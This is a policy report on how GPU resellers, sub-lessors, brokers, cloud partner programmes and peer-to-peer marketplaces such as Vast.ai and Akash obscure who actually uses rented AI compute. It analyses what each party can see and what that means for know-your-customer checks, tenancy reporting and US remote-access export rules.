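# GPU resellers, sub-leases and compute marketplaces in the reporting of who uses AI compute

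## Renting AI chips and reporting who uses them

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. The most common of these chips is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A large model needs thousands of GPUs in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them and a fast internal network to connect them. Many AI developers rent this capacity because building it is so expensive, and some of the companies they rent from rent the chips from someone else.

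A government that wants to know who uses AI compute on a large scale can require the companies that rent it out to name their customers. If a customer has resold or sub-leased the compute, the government learns the middleman's name but not the user's.

### The parties to a rental

A provider that rents out AI compute assigns each customer a number of servers in a data centre. The customer connects to them over a network, loads its code and data, and pays for the time. Heim, Fist and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes two usual arrangements: on-demand use, billed by the second or the hour, and reserved capacity, booked for days or months. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023) reported that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, though it was describing a year of acute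 shortage.

Between the building and the person whose program runs there may be several companies.

| Party | What it does |
|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Runs the building and the machines where the chips physically sit |
| Cloud provider | Rents out computing capacity over a network, whether or not it owns the chips |
| Neocloud | A smaller cloud provider that mainly rents out GPUs |
| Reseller | Rents capacity and rents it on to its own customers in its own name |
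| Sub-lessor | Has reserved capacity as a customer and rents part of it to someone else |
| Broker | Matches buyer and seller for a fee without renting the capacity itself |
| Peer-to-peer marketplace | Runs a platform on which many independent owners list machines for strangers to rent |
| End user | The party whose work runs on the chips |

Intermediaries are the resellers, sub-lessors, brokers and marketplaces. The resale chain is the sequence of contracts from the data-centre operator to the end user. One company can have more than one role. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, operate data centres and sell cloud services from them. A neocloud that rents another company's GPUs to fill an order is a reseller for that order.

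The size of a rental also needs a unit. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) gives the definition of TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 counts each one as a multiplication and an addition. Lockwood calculates in *peak FLOPS* that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives roughly 15,830, and the H100's official rating is 15,832 TPP. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their ratings, so a thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million.

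### Computing power that crosses a border

When a developer in one country rents GPUs in another, nothing passes through customs. For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, held that its rules did not apply to a seller of computing capacity, because such a seller "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls it widely cited.

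By the end of 2023, Heim and Egan had told BIS that its controls did not stop Chinese entities from using restricted chips through the cloud. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that US rules barred companies headquartered in China from buying the best AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips abroad, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand later rose into the top ten importers. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such renting. The import figures do not measure renting, since some of those chips were probably smuggled into China. Still, A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also describes restricted companies renting chips in third countries, and BIS (2026) said it acted because of remote access through data centres there.

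Renting chips has some advantages over smuggling them. A smuggled chip still needs a building, a power supply and a network, while a rented cluster comes assembled. But the renter keeps no chips when the contract ends, and the provider can cut off access before then.

### What a tenancy report is for

A tenancy report is a notification to a state or treaty body of who rents AI compute, how much and where. Counting chips does not provide this information. Suppose two states agree to limit the training of very large models, and each lets inspectors count the AI chips on its territory. Developers from either state could still do the forbidden training on rented chips in a third country, and both counts would still be accurate. Export controls already have this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they assume restricted parties can be kept from obtaining equivalent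 compute through cloud services, but do not themselves provide a way to do this.

Heim and colleagues list three uses for a provider's records. A government can use the totals to see how much compute different sectors use and how AI development is changing. It can use the names to see which companies are using the compute, which matters if some of them need a licence or are under sanctions. After an accident or a crime, investigators can use the records to help find the developer responsible. A wrong name has little effect on the totals, because the chips were in use whoever rented them, but in the other two cases it can lead officials to the wrong company.

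A state can require compute providers to keep records without requiring them to report those records. Heim and colleagues would often have providers hand over records only when an authority with legal powers asks for them, and would reserve automatic reporting for cases such as a very large training run. Heim and Egan also proposed a lighter arrangement for smaller users, in which US providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted. A sudden rise in one region would be a warning sign. These regional totals would be reliable only if the customer's address were also the end user's address.

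No treaty requires tenancy reports today. The nearest equivalents are national, and most of the experience with them is American. A US proposal of January 2024 would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers. The Remote Access Rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates to 19 November 2026, is a licensing rule. It applies where a data centre gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the equivalent of 758 H100s. Access through an intermediary counts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

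### Cloud providers as a point of oversight

The idea of asking cloud providers about their customers entered AI policy mainly through a small group of researchers around the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government borrow know-your-customer checks from banking. Banks must establish who a client is before serving them, and compute providers would do the same for anyone renting more than a set amount of compute. Heim and seven co-authors developed the proposal at length in 2024.

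Heim and colleagues observe that regulators depended largely on what AI companies chose to disclose about themselves, and that compute providers could serve as a second source. There are far fewer of these providers than banks, each typically serves several AI developers, and all of them meter usage for billing. Governments already use private firms in this way when they require airlines to verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. Heim and colleagues call the provider an "intermediary" because it stands between the regulator and the developer, a different meaning from the intermediary in a resale chain. Under their proposal, the provider would secure the models on its machines, keep records, verify what customers tell it, and withhold compute from those who break the rules.

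Record keeping and verification matter most for a tenancy report, and verification starts with the customer's identity. Providers commonly hold a customer's legal name, bank details and tax number, and the network addresses its staff log in from. Heim and colleagues concede that a customer can falsify much of this. They suggest that providers check the few customers large enough to matter the way banks check risky clients. A bank may commission an intelligence report on such a client's "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control a company.

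Compute accounting, their term for estimating how much compute a customer has consumed, stands on firmer ground. In its simplest form it needs only billing data:

compute used ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. A customer with 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation has used about 10²⁴ operations. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110 (revoked in January 2025), required developers to report training runs at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is 100 times as many. The customer may have divided the month among several projects, so the estimate is an upper limit for any one of them. Providers can refine it by measuring power draw, network traffic or activity on the chips. Heim and Egan wanted warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent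 of the threshold, and wanted access cut off if the customer reached the threshold without having passed the identity check.

It is harder to tell what the chips were used for. Researchers trained software on technical data from more than 3,000 AI jobs, and it sorted jobs by type of model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that it would work as well in commercial data centres, because the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a provider would have. An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

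The evidence that providers hold the necessary data is modest. It consists of conversations with companies, including six interviews with commercial providers, and a sample of privacy policies. This is enough to show that they hold billing data, which no provider could do without. Heim and colleagues judge those data "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to alter. A provider's figure for how much compute a customer used is therefore much more trustworthy than its record of the customer's name.

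### Where the customer is not the user

Both the 2023 comment and the 2024 paper treat the company that signs the contract as the company whose work runs on the chips. Heim and Egan write that know-your-customer checks can give providers "end-user awareness", but neither text has a procedure for a customer whose own business is renting out compute. Resellers come up only in descriptions of what the US government was planning to require of them.

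The assumption was reasonable for the cases they had in mind. Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million at cloud prices. Fewer than a dozen organisations trained models near that scale. Providers often built the cluster to such a customer's needs, so their engineers would have known whom they were building it for. The assumption weakens as the threshold falls. The Remote Access Rule begins to apply at a rental of 758 H100s, which is about one sixty-third of that size and not far above the 512 chips at which negotiations used to start. Many more companies can place an order that small, and a reseller among them would not stand out.

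Heim and Egan expected evasion. They discuss customers who disguise a training run as other work, or split it among several providers so that no single bill reaches the threshold. They also consider shell companies, and would require the names of a customer's beneficial owners and key staff. That works when the hidden user owns or controls the company that signs the contract, but it can miss the customers of a reseller, who may own no part of it.

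Suppose a cloud provider rents 1,000 H100s for a year to a company in the same city. It checks the company's registration, owners and bank account, finds them in order, and files a tenancy report listing the company's name, the chips' combined performance (15.8 million TPP) and the data centre's address. Every entry is true, but the company is a reseller that has rented all the chips to an AI developer abroad, and the developer's name isn't in the report. If the reseller had instead divided the chips among fifty small firms, the report would have been identical, and officials would have mistaken the fifty firms for one large user.

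Heim and Egan preferred controls on cloud access over controls on exported chips, partly because an exporter loses track of a chip after the first sale. A cloud provider likewise loses track of who uses its capacity when a reseller rents it to others. But the chips are still in the data centre, so the provider can cut off the reseller and its customers once somebody gives it a reason to.

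## How rented capacity is resold and what the original provider can still see

Resale is an ordinary part of the cloud business, and some of the best-known AI companies take part in it. Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025) described one lawful chain. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, would supply GPU capacity to Google's cloud unit. Google would then sell that capacity, along with some of its own, to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and all three companies declined to comment.

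Each company had a commercial reason for the arrangement. OpenAI's demand for compute was growing quickly, and Google's cloud unit gained a large customer. CoreWeave had earned about 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, so adding Google made it less dependent on one customer. Industry insiders told Reuters that having a customer with Google's finances would also help CoreWeave borrow on better terms.

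OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave directly. It signed a five-year contract worth $11.9 billion in March 2025, and two later deals brought the total to as much as $22.4 billion by September, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave expands OpenAI pact with new $6.5 billion contract* (2025). If the arrangement with Google went ahead as reported, CoreWeave's customer list puts some of the machines OpenAI uses under OpenAI's name and others under Google's. An official who read the list would underestimate OpenAI's use of CoreWeave's machines, although nobody had tried to hide it.

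### How many companies resell

Recent counts of GPU clouds differ widely. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209, up from the firm's counts of 169 in March 2025 and 124 in October 2024, though part of the rise may come from a more thorough search. *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), from the commercial directory viabandwidth, lists 588 companies as of July 2026. Its total is higher partly because it includes general-purpose clouds that also rent out GPUs.

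The directory also sorts companies by where their capacity comes from. It classes 375 as direct operators with their own infrastructure, 76 as resellers and 32 as marketplaces, and leaves 105 unclassified. Resellers and marketplaces make up 18 per cent of the list. If every unclassified company were a reseller or marketplace, the share would be 36 per cent.

viabandwidth gives a much higher figure elsewhere in the same report, where it puts 431 companies, or 73 per cent, on capacity that belongs to someone else. That group consists of every company that does not run its own block of internet addresses, and it includes 218 that the directory itself classes as direct operators. A company can own its GPUs and still use the network of the building they stand in, so the lower range is the better guide.

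Even the lower range is only a rough count of declared resellers, and the amount of compute that passes through them is unknown. A firm like Google would presumably count as a direct operator, however much CoreWeave capacity it resells. viabandwidth leaves out chips and revenue because no directory can verify them. Nanos and colleagues report that the clouds they rate highest took nearly $400 billion in orders between late March and November 2025, but they do not separate capacity that customers use from capacity that customers resell.

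Some resellers do not advertise that they are resellers. When Nanos and colleagues tested rented machines, they looked up each machine's internet address in whois, a public register of who holds which addresses. For many of the smaller providers, the address belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. An inspector with a login to a rented machine could run the same check in seconds. The check identifies the company that hosts the machine, but it does not help an official who starts at the data centre to find the user.

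### Resale through a large cloud's partners

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google sell some of their cloud services through partner companies. The partner handles billing and support, and often adds its own software or advice. This suits the many customers who want a supplier to set the service up for them, and it brings the cloud provider customers it would otherwise have to find and serve itself.

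The contracts can run through several companies. AWS sells to a distributor, the distributor sells to what AWS calls a distribution seller, and the seller deals with the end customer. Payment goes back up the same chain. AWS (2021) allowed two kinds of account in its terms for distribution sellers. Under the first, the end customer has its own AWS account in its full legal name and accepts AWS's own service agreement. Its contract with the seller sets the price. The customer holds the root login, which gives complete control of the account.

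Under the second kind, the distributor owns the account, and the distributor's name appears in the company-name field. The end customer has a contract with the seller but not with AWS. The customer normally uses a limited login that the seller passes on. The distributor may hand over the root login instead, but only after giving AWS at least 30 days' notice.

AWS may have little contact with the end customer even when it has the customer's name. One support option in the 2021 terms required the partner to handle every request for help and barred the end customer from contacting AWS directly, so an AWS engineer working on a technical fault would talk to the partner. AWS could withdraw the option from a partner that failed to stop its customers from contacting AWS.

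In a newer arrangement called Billing Transfer, which AWS (2025) introduced in November 2025, a partner takes over the bills while the customer continues to manage its own accounts. In traditional resale, the partner often holds the root login, according to SoftwareOne (2026), a reseller that offers Billing Transfer. The service does not cover AWS's regions in China or its US government cloud. SoftwareOne says that, as of April 2026, it also excluded private pricing agreements, the negotiated discounts that a customer renting hundreds of GPUs would probably want.

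### Clouds that rent from other clouds

A cloud provider that runs short of GPUs can lease a block of machines from another provider for a fixed rent. The renting provider installs its own software, issues logins to its own customers and collects their payments. Those customers may never learn who owns the machines, and the owner's records list only the renting provider for the whole block.

Power supply is one reason for this trade. Bitcoin miners spent years securing sites with the large electricity connections that AI data centres now need. According to Nanos and colleagues, a miner can rent the powered building to a company that brings its own servers, or buy GPUs and rent out the bare machines. IREN, an Australian mining company, bought GPUs to rent out in a deal to supply Microsoft with 200 megawatts of GPU capacity in Childress, Texas. Microsoft announced a similar deal with Lambda,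 a neocloud, on the same day in November 2025, according to The Information's *Coreweave* page.

In a tenancy report, IREN would list Microsoft as the customer for all of that capacity, whether Microsoft used it for its own models or sold it to others. Nanos and colleagues name OpenAI and Anthropic, another large AI developer, as the ultimate users of much of the compute in wholesale deals like this.

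Providers also rent capacity because of its location. viabandwidth counts 80 clouds that mainly serve a single country or region, often because their customers must keep data there. A provider with no data centre in a country can offer a local service by renting from a provider that has one.

Long contracts also lead to resale. A neocloud that borrows money to buy GPUs wants customers who commit for years on take-or-pay terms, under which they pay whether or not they use the machines. CoreWeave also has an order worth $6.3 billion that requires Nvidia to buy any capacity left unused by CoreWeave's customers through 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Nvidia designs and supplies CoreWeave's chips and owns shares in the company, and under this contract it could also become a customer.

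### Sub-leases, brokers and aggregators

A customer on a take-or-pay contract can end up with more GPUs than it needs. Suppose an AI start-up reserved 500 GPUs for three years at $2.50 an hour each and now uses 300. The idle 200 cost it about $4.4 million a year. If it sub-leases them at $1.80 an hour, it recovers about $3.2 million of that. Such a discount is plausible because H100 rental prices fell steeply in the year to November 2025, as Nanos and colleagues note.

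The start-up signs the sub-lease, collects the rent and keeps paying the cloud provider. It gives the sub-tenant logins to part of its cluster, which may look to the provider like accounts for new employees. Public evidence of such sub-leases is scarce, so nobody can say how common they are. They would be hard to find anyway because a start-up with spare GPUs, unlike a full-time reseller with a website and a price list, may make one private deal and never describe itself as a cloud business.

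Buyers use brokers because there are hundreds of sellers and the price of a large cluster is negotiable. A brokered deal leaves a clearer record because the buyer signs with the cloud, gets its login there and pays it directly, while the broker receives only a fee. The cloud's tenancy report therefore names the right company, unless the buyer itself resells.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, from October 2024, divides suppliers into four groups and puts brokers, platforms and aggregators in the same one. This makes sense for a buyer comparing prices, but for reporting who uses the compute, it combines companies that never hold the capacity with companies that rent it in their own name.

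An aggregator offers machines from many clouds through one website or programming interface. Developers don't have to open an account with each cloud, and the clouds rent out machines that would otherwise sit idle. Brev, which Nvidia bought in 2024, rents out GPUs from neoclouds such as Verda. Nanos and colleagues said the offers appeared to reach Brev through Shadeform, another company that connects to many clouds. If so, two companies' systems stand between the developer and Verda.

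Some aggregators rent machines in their own name, issue the logins and charge the user, which makes them resellers. Others provide only a control panel for accounts the user already has. Nvidia described another of its services, DGX Cloud Lepton, as a marketplace that connects developers to tens of thousands of GPUs. When Nanos and colleagues tried it in late 2025, they found no clouds to rent from and had to connect machines they managed and paid for elsewhere. Any cloud provider that rented them those machines would already have had their names.

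### What each company can see

What a company can report depends on the contracts it has signed and the equipment it runs. The table covers a chain with one reseller between the cloud provider and the end user, and includes a broker for comparison. It lists the cloud provider separately from a data-centre operator that rents out only the powered building. The entries on billing and hardware use are based on the data that Heim and colleagues found cloud providers hold. The other entries follow from who signs each contract and who runs each machine.

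| Fact about the end user | Operator of the building only | Cloud provider that runs the servers | Reseller that signs with the end user | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | No | Only if the reseller passes it on | Yes, as the end user states it | Yes, at the time of the deal |
| Beneficial owner | No | Only if it makes the reseller ask | Only if it asks | Only if it asks |
| Payment | No | The reseller's payment only | Yes | Its own fee only |
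| Network addresses | Rarely | Yes, unless the reseller routes users through its own gateway | Yes, at login | No |
| Chip-hours | No | The reseller's total | Yes, for each customer | The amount agreed at the start |
| Power draw | Total for the site | Yes, for each server | Only what the server's own sensors show | No |
| Content of the work | No | Not normally | Only if it runs the user's software | No |

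The cloud provider has better data on the hardware, while the reseller has better data on who is using it. The reseller's usage figures are harder for an outsider to trust, because the reseller could alter them before anyone checked. In a longer chain, a reseller in the middle has worse data than either, because it runs no servers and has no contract with the user.

Bank account details can help a provider confirm who a customer is, but they are much less useful when capacity is resold, because the money comes from the reseller's bank. Network addresses may still indicate the user's country or office, but a user can disguise them with a virtual private network, and a reseller can do so by making all its customers log in through one gateway.

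On a reserved contract, the provider bills for every hour of every machine, even when the machines are idle, so billed chip-hours can overstate actual use. The provider can tell from power readings that the machines are busy, but not who is using them.

The provider may have a better clue in the fast network that connects the servers, which in many clusters is InfiniBand. Software under the provider's control gives each connection a number called a partition key, and data can pass only between connections whose keys match. Nanos and colleagues write that providers often need to separate tenants from each other and also separate sub-tenants within one tenant's machines. A reseller that wants to separate its sub-tenants this way would have to ask the provider, which would then have a list of the groups and their sizes, but not their names.

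Not every provider could produce such a list. On many of the services that Nanos and colleagues tested, the provider had set the partition keys wrongly or not at all, so testers who had rented two or four servers could see other customers' machines on the network. These providers, too, would have to file accurate tenancy reports.

### Whole machines, virtual machines and encrypted computing

CoreWeave and Oracle favour bare metal, one of the two main ways providers rent out servers. The customer gets the whole server, usually with eight GPUs, and controls everything from the operating system up. The provider does not normally see what runs there, but it controls the network through a separate processor in the server, called a data processing unit, so it can still record traffic and disconnect the machine.

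Nebius and Crusoe, two other neoclouds, rent out virtual machines. The provider's software, called a hypervisor, runs underneath the customer's operating system and can divide one server among several customers. Nanos and colleagues say its advantages include faster set-up and the ability to save a snapshot of a machine's complete state. A provider that can copy this state could in principle also inspect it, although its contracts and privacy law may forbid that.

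A reseller has the most freedom when it rents bare metal. It can install its own hypervisor and divide an eight-GPU server among eight customers, and the provider will still see one busy server. If the reseller instead rents a separate virtual machine for each customer, the provider can at least count the machines. But a reseller can also put several customers on one virtual machine by giving each a user account.

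What the original provider can see also depends on who operates the cluster's software. Many AI clusters run Slurm, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to servers. Slurm can keep a database of who ran which job. The provider holds that database if it operates Slurm for the reseller, but not if the reseller installs its own copy. The database identifies users by account name, so someone must still link each account to a company.

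Confidential computing prevents the provider from looking inside a virtual machine. The processor encrypts the data in the machine's memory with keys that the provider does not have. The provider can still measure power, network traffic and hours of use. At present, a provider needs the customer's code and data to check what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, confidential computing might also help regulators by letting a customer prove such facts without disclosing anything else.

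That would prove something about a program, but a tenancy report is about the company using it. The company's name comes from contracts and identity checks, which encryption does not affect. A state that wants only names and quantities therefore loses little information when customers encrypt their work, but it would lose much more if it also wanted to know what the work was for.

### What the partner programmes ask for

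The three largest American clouds already collect the names of customers who buy through their partners. AWS's 2021 terms required the distributor to report monthly on every account in the programme. The report had to include the seller's name, the end customer's company name, email domain, city, region, country and postcode, and whether the customer was a public body. This requirement also covered accounts that belonged to the distributor, but for those AWS relied solely on its partners to identify the customer.

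AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024) describes what AWS sees when an end customer has its own account. The company name, email address and root login are the customer's, but the billing and tax details are the distributor's. Depending on a setting, the distributor either sees only usage and invoices, or has full control over what the customer's accounts can do and may be able to read the customer's data. The guide adds that some distributors may instead give customers access to the distributor's accounts, so the second arrangement from 2021 was still in use.

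AWS has since given partners a software interface for registering whom they sell to. AWS's *CreateRelationship* page lists required entries including a 12-digit account number, the type of relationship, the business sector and a display name of up to 30 characters. It has no entry for a legal name or a beneficial owner, though AWS could use the account number to look up whatever name is on the account. AWS's *Channel relationships* page gives three types of relationship, for end customers, sellers further down the chain and the partner's own use, so the system already distinguishes a reseller from a user.

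AWS's 2021 terms also set one limit on further resale. The seller had to ensure that an end customer did not sell, transfer or sublicense its login for one of the distributor's accounts, except to agents and subcontractors working for that customer. The clause covers handing over the login, so an end customer that ran other people's jobs under its own login would not obviously break it.

Microsoft checks the format of the customer details its partners enter. It requires complete customer information before a partner can place a new order, according to *Validate company names, customer names, and email addresses*. It rejects company names such as "999". It also rejects email addresses at the partner's own domain, which makes it harder for a partner to register itself as a customer. On the *Create a customer* page, Microsoft asks for the company's registered name and address. According to *How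 to add a new customer record in Partner Center*, the partner must also add a company registration number in some countries, and must always confirm that the customer has accepted Microsoft's own agreement.

Smaller Microsoft resellers can ask to be linked to an existing customer, but only a partner that deals directly with Microsoft can add a new one. The duty to enter the customer's name therefore falls on a company that has a contract with Microsoft, even when another company made the sale.

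A Google reseller enters the customer's name, internet domain and address, and Google identifies the customer by domain. Contact details are optional for a customer that buys only Google Cloud. Each order creates a separate billing subaccount, so Google can see how much each named customer uses. If the customer later changes its details in its own Google settings, the reseller's record does not update, and Google tells resellers to remind customers to report changes. The customer record in Google's API has a field for a partner between the distributor and the customer.

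All three companies require the name of the end customer, and resellers accept this as a condition of doing business. That weakens any claim that a duty to disclose customers would make resale unworkable. The programmes still fall short of what a tenancy report needs, because none of the entries described here identifies a beneficial owner, a false but plausible name would pass Microsoft's format rules, and the "end customer" may have customers of its own.

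The programmes also cover only part of the market. They serve general cloud customers, most of whom never rent a GPU cluster, and do not apply when a neocloud rents a thousand GPUs to a reseller. In that case, the two companies negotiate their own contract and rarely publish it. Whether the reseller must name its customers depends on the terms the neocloud asked for.

### An invented chain

In a hypothetical example, cloud A runs 2,048 H100s at one site. Reseller B rents half of them and passes most of its share on to reseller C and marketplace D. Company X, an AI developer, rents from A, C and D.

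| Supplier | Who gets the GPUs | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | Reseller B | 1,024 |
| Cloud A | Company X | 300 |
| Cloud A | Other customers | 724 |
| Reseller B | Reseller C | 700 |
| Reseller B | Marketplace D | 200 |
| Reseller B | B's own use | 124 |
| Reseller C | Company X | 300 |
| Reseller C | Other customers | 400 |
| Marketplace D | Company X | 200 |

X has 800 GPUs at the site, more than the 758 at which the Remote Access Rule can apply, but each of its three contracts covers well under 758. A's records list X as the customer for 300 GPUs and B as the customer for 1,024. B has contracts with C and D and may never have heard of X. C and D each have X as a customer, and neither has any reason to know about the other or about X's direct contract with A.

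A could still find signs that the three groups of machines share a user. If X's staff log in to all of them from the same office, and neither C nor D hides the addresses, A's network logs would show the same address connecting to machines rented to two different customers. If X wanted to train a single model on all 800 GPUs, the three groups would need matching partition keys to exchange data at full speed, and on a properly configured network only A could set them. If X instead runs three separate clusters and connects through a private network service, A would have neither clue.

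## Peer-to-peer GPU marketplaces

Marketplace D in the example rented its GPUs from a reseller, but a peer-to-peer marketplace usually doesn't rent GPUs from anyone. Owners list their machines on it, and they range from data centres to people with a gaming computer.

Vast.ai, a company based in California, runs a marketplace that connects GPU owners with renters. Akash also connects them, but it consists of open-source software and a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Holders of its digital token, AKT, vote on changes. A government that wanted a report on Vast.ai's marketplace could ask the company for it, but with Akash it would find mostly software.

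### From listing to payment

To list a machine on Vast.ai, an owner opens a host account, passes an identity check, signs a hosting agreement and installs the company's software, according to Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The owner then sets a price. Vast.ai accepts people with a single workstation as well as companies with many servers.

Software then tests the machine and decides whether to mark it as verified. Vast.ai's *Understanding Verification* lists the criteria as reliability, the quality of the hardware and network, speed on typical AI jobs, and renters' demand for that kind of machine. A machine with eight GPUs of one type is more likely to be verified than a machine with one. This verification does not cover the owner's identity.

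A renter on Vast.ai searches the listings by GPU type and price and accepts an offer, which creates a contract between the renter and the GPU's owner. Vast.ai's contractual role therefore looks like a broker's, but the company also meters the use, collects the rent and pays the owner, so it knows far more about each rental than a broker would.

The renter's job runs in a container, a package of programs and files that the operating system separates from the rest of the machine. Containers keep renters away from each other's data. Protection from the machine's owner varies, because Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* acknowledges that an individual may lack the security procedures of a professional data centre. Renters connect directly to the machine over the internet, so the owner can record their network addresses.

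Renters learn little about who owns the machines they use. *Vast.ai*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes renting a machine in Czechia without being told whose it was. An address lookup suggested one of two hosting organisations, E-Infra or Zoner Cloud.

Renters on Vast.ai pay in advance, and the company deducts the cost of GPU time by the second. It pays the GPUs' owners through services such as PayPal, Wise and Stripe.

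On Akash, a renter posts a description of the machine it needs, owners bid, and the blockchain records the lease when the renter accepts a bid. The payment system changed on 23 March 2026. A renter's payment now buys AKT on the open market, according to *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026). The system destroys those tokens and issues ACT, a stable-value token that holders cannot transfer to each other. The owner receives ACT and can convert it back into AKT. Renters and owners get predictable prices, and every rental adds to the demand for AKT.

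### Identity checks and payments

Vast.ai checks GPU owners more thoroughly than renters, and its strictest checks apply to owners who want its data-centre label. They need at least five servers, a registered business, a security certificate for the building, government identity documents for the business's owners, and a contract or invoice linking the business to the building. According to Vast.ai's *Security and Compliance at Vast AI*, the company also verifies these partners' ownership structure and source of funds, which is close to what a bank asks of a risky client.

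A renter needs a verified email address and a deposit of at least $5. The sign-up steps do not include providing an identity document. According to Vast.ai's *Billing* page, the company takes cards through the payment processor Stripe and cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com. Card numbers go straight to Stripe, so Vast.ai never sees them. The renter chooses the name on the invoice, and if it is left blank, the invoice shows the account's email address.

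A Vast.ai renter can send prepaid credit to another user by entering that user's email address. The person who paid may therefore not be the person who rents the GPUs, although Vast.ai has a record of the transfer. Vast.ai's *Agent-Ready AI Infrastructure* also advertises that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can find and rent machines with "No humans required."

These checks protect renters from bad machines and dishonest owners, which a marketplace needs to do to attract customers, but they do little to identify the renters.

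Akash Network's *Billing & Credits* (2025) recommends that users who want the most control and privacy pay from a cryptocurrency wallet connected to the Akash Console, the project's website for renting machines. Other users log in with an email address or a Google or GitHub account and pay by card or bank transfer through Stripe. New users got $10 of free credit without supplying a card or a wallet.

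According to Akash Network's *Console* planning note, anyone can look up a wallet's spending on the public ledger, while the Console gets card users' invoices from Stripe. An official could therefore see what a wallet spent without asking anyone, but would not know whose wallet it was.

Akash's checks on owners are still under development. Overclock Labs, the company that does much of the project's programming, says in its funding request *Core Engineering* (2026) that the blockchain gives renters no trustworthy signal of an owner's quality or authenticity. The company asked for $292,581 from a common fund, partly to build a system that would let renters choose owners by verified tier.

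| | Vast.ai | Akash |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A company | Token holders vote on the software; several parties build and maintain it |
| Check on owners | Identity check for all; ownership and source of funds for data-centre partners | A system of verified tiers under development in 2026 |
| Check on renters | Verified email address | A wallet, or an email, Google or GitHub login |
| Payment | Card or cryptocurrency, in advance | Cryptocurrency, card, bank transfer and others |
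| Advertised or reported size | More than 20,000 GPUs | 217 GPUs available on one day in 2026 |

io.net, another network that pays owners in its own token, accepts cards from $10 as well as cryptocurrency. It offers invoices and wire transfers to customers who spend at least $5,000 a month. A large customer that prefers to pay by wire leaves a bank record, but nothing in these payment options would force a customer with something to hide to choose one.

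### How far to trust the counts

Vast.ai advertises more than 20,000 GPUs of over 68 types in more than 40 data centres on its home page, and more than 10,000 GPUs on another page, *Instant GPUs. Transparent Pricing*. Both statements can be true, but a government would need a more precise count. The GPU types range from the RTX 3090, an older gaming card that rents for about $0.14 an hour, to data-centre chips such as the H200, which rents for about $2.53.

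The company says it has "hundreds of hosts". If that means fewer than a thousand, the average host has at least 20 GPUs, so people with one gaming computer probably supply only a small share of the GPUs.

Akash is much smaller. AMBCrypto (2026), a trade publication, reported 61 active providers and 217 available GPUs, using figures from a site that tracks the network. The GPU count may leave out GPUs that were already rented. Javed reports that customers had spent a total of $5 million on Akash's compute by early 2026, which also suggests a small market.

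Other marketplaces publish numbers that are harder to believe. GPU.net advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *GPU.net* that every time they tried to rent an H100 or H200 in the SXM version, which large clusters normally use, they got a booking error. They eventually got a single H100 of another version and a machine with two L40S cards. A marketplace that lists other clouds' machines may count GPUs that it cannot deliver.

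Owners can also register GPUs that do not exist. People did this on io.net in 2024, when the company was preparing to reward GPU owners with its new token, in order to collect a share. The number of active GPUs on the network fell steeply when io.net tightened its checks. It added a recurring test that requires a machine to complete a computing task that a fake GPU would fail. Such a test gives some assurance that a chip exists, but does not identify who is renting it.

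The false registrations made supply look larger than it was. Someone trying to avoid a tenancy report would instead want to make their use look smaller. A state that relied on marketplace figures would have to guard against both.

### Capacity compared with the threshold

Vast.ai's 20,000 GPUs probably have several times the Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12 million TPP in total. If all of them were H100s, they would have about 317 million TPP, or 26 times the threshold. If they were all RTX 4090s, a gaming card rated at about 5,300 TPP, they would have 106 million, or nine times the threshold. The actual total is uncertain because the mix includes both kinds of card and some weaker ones.

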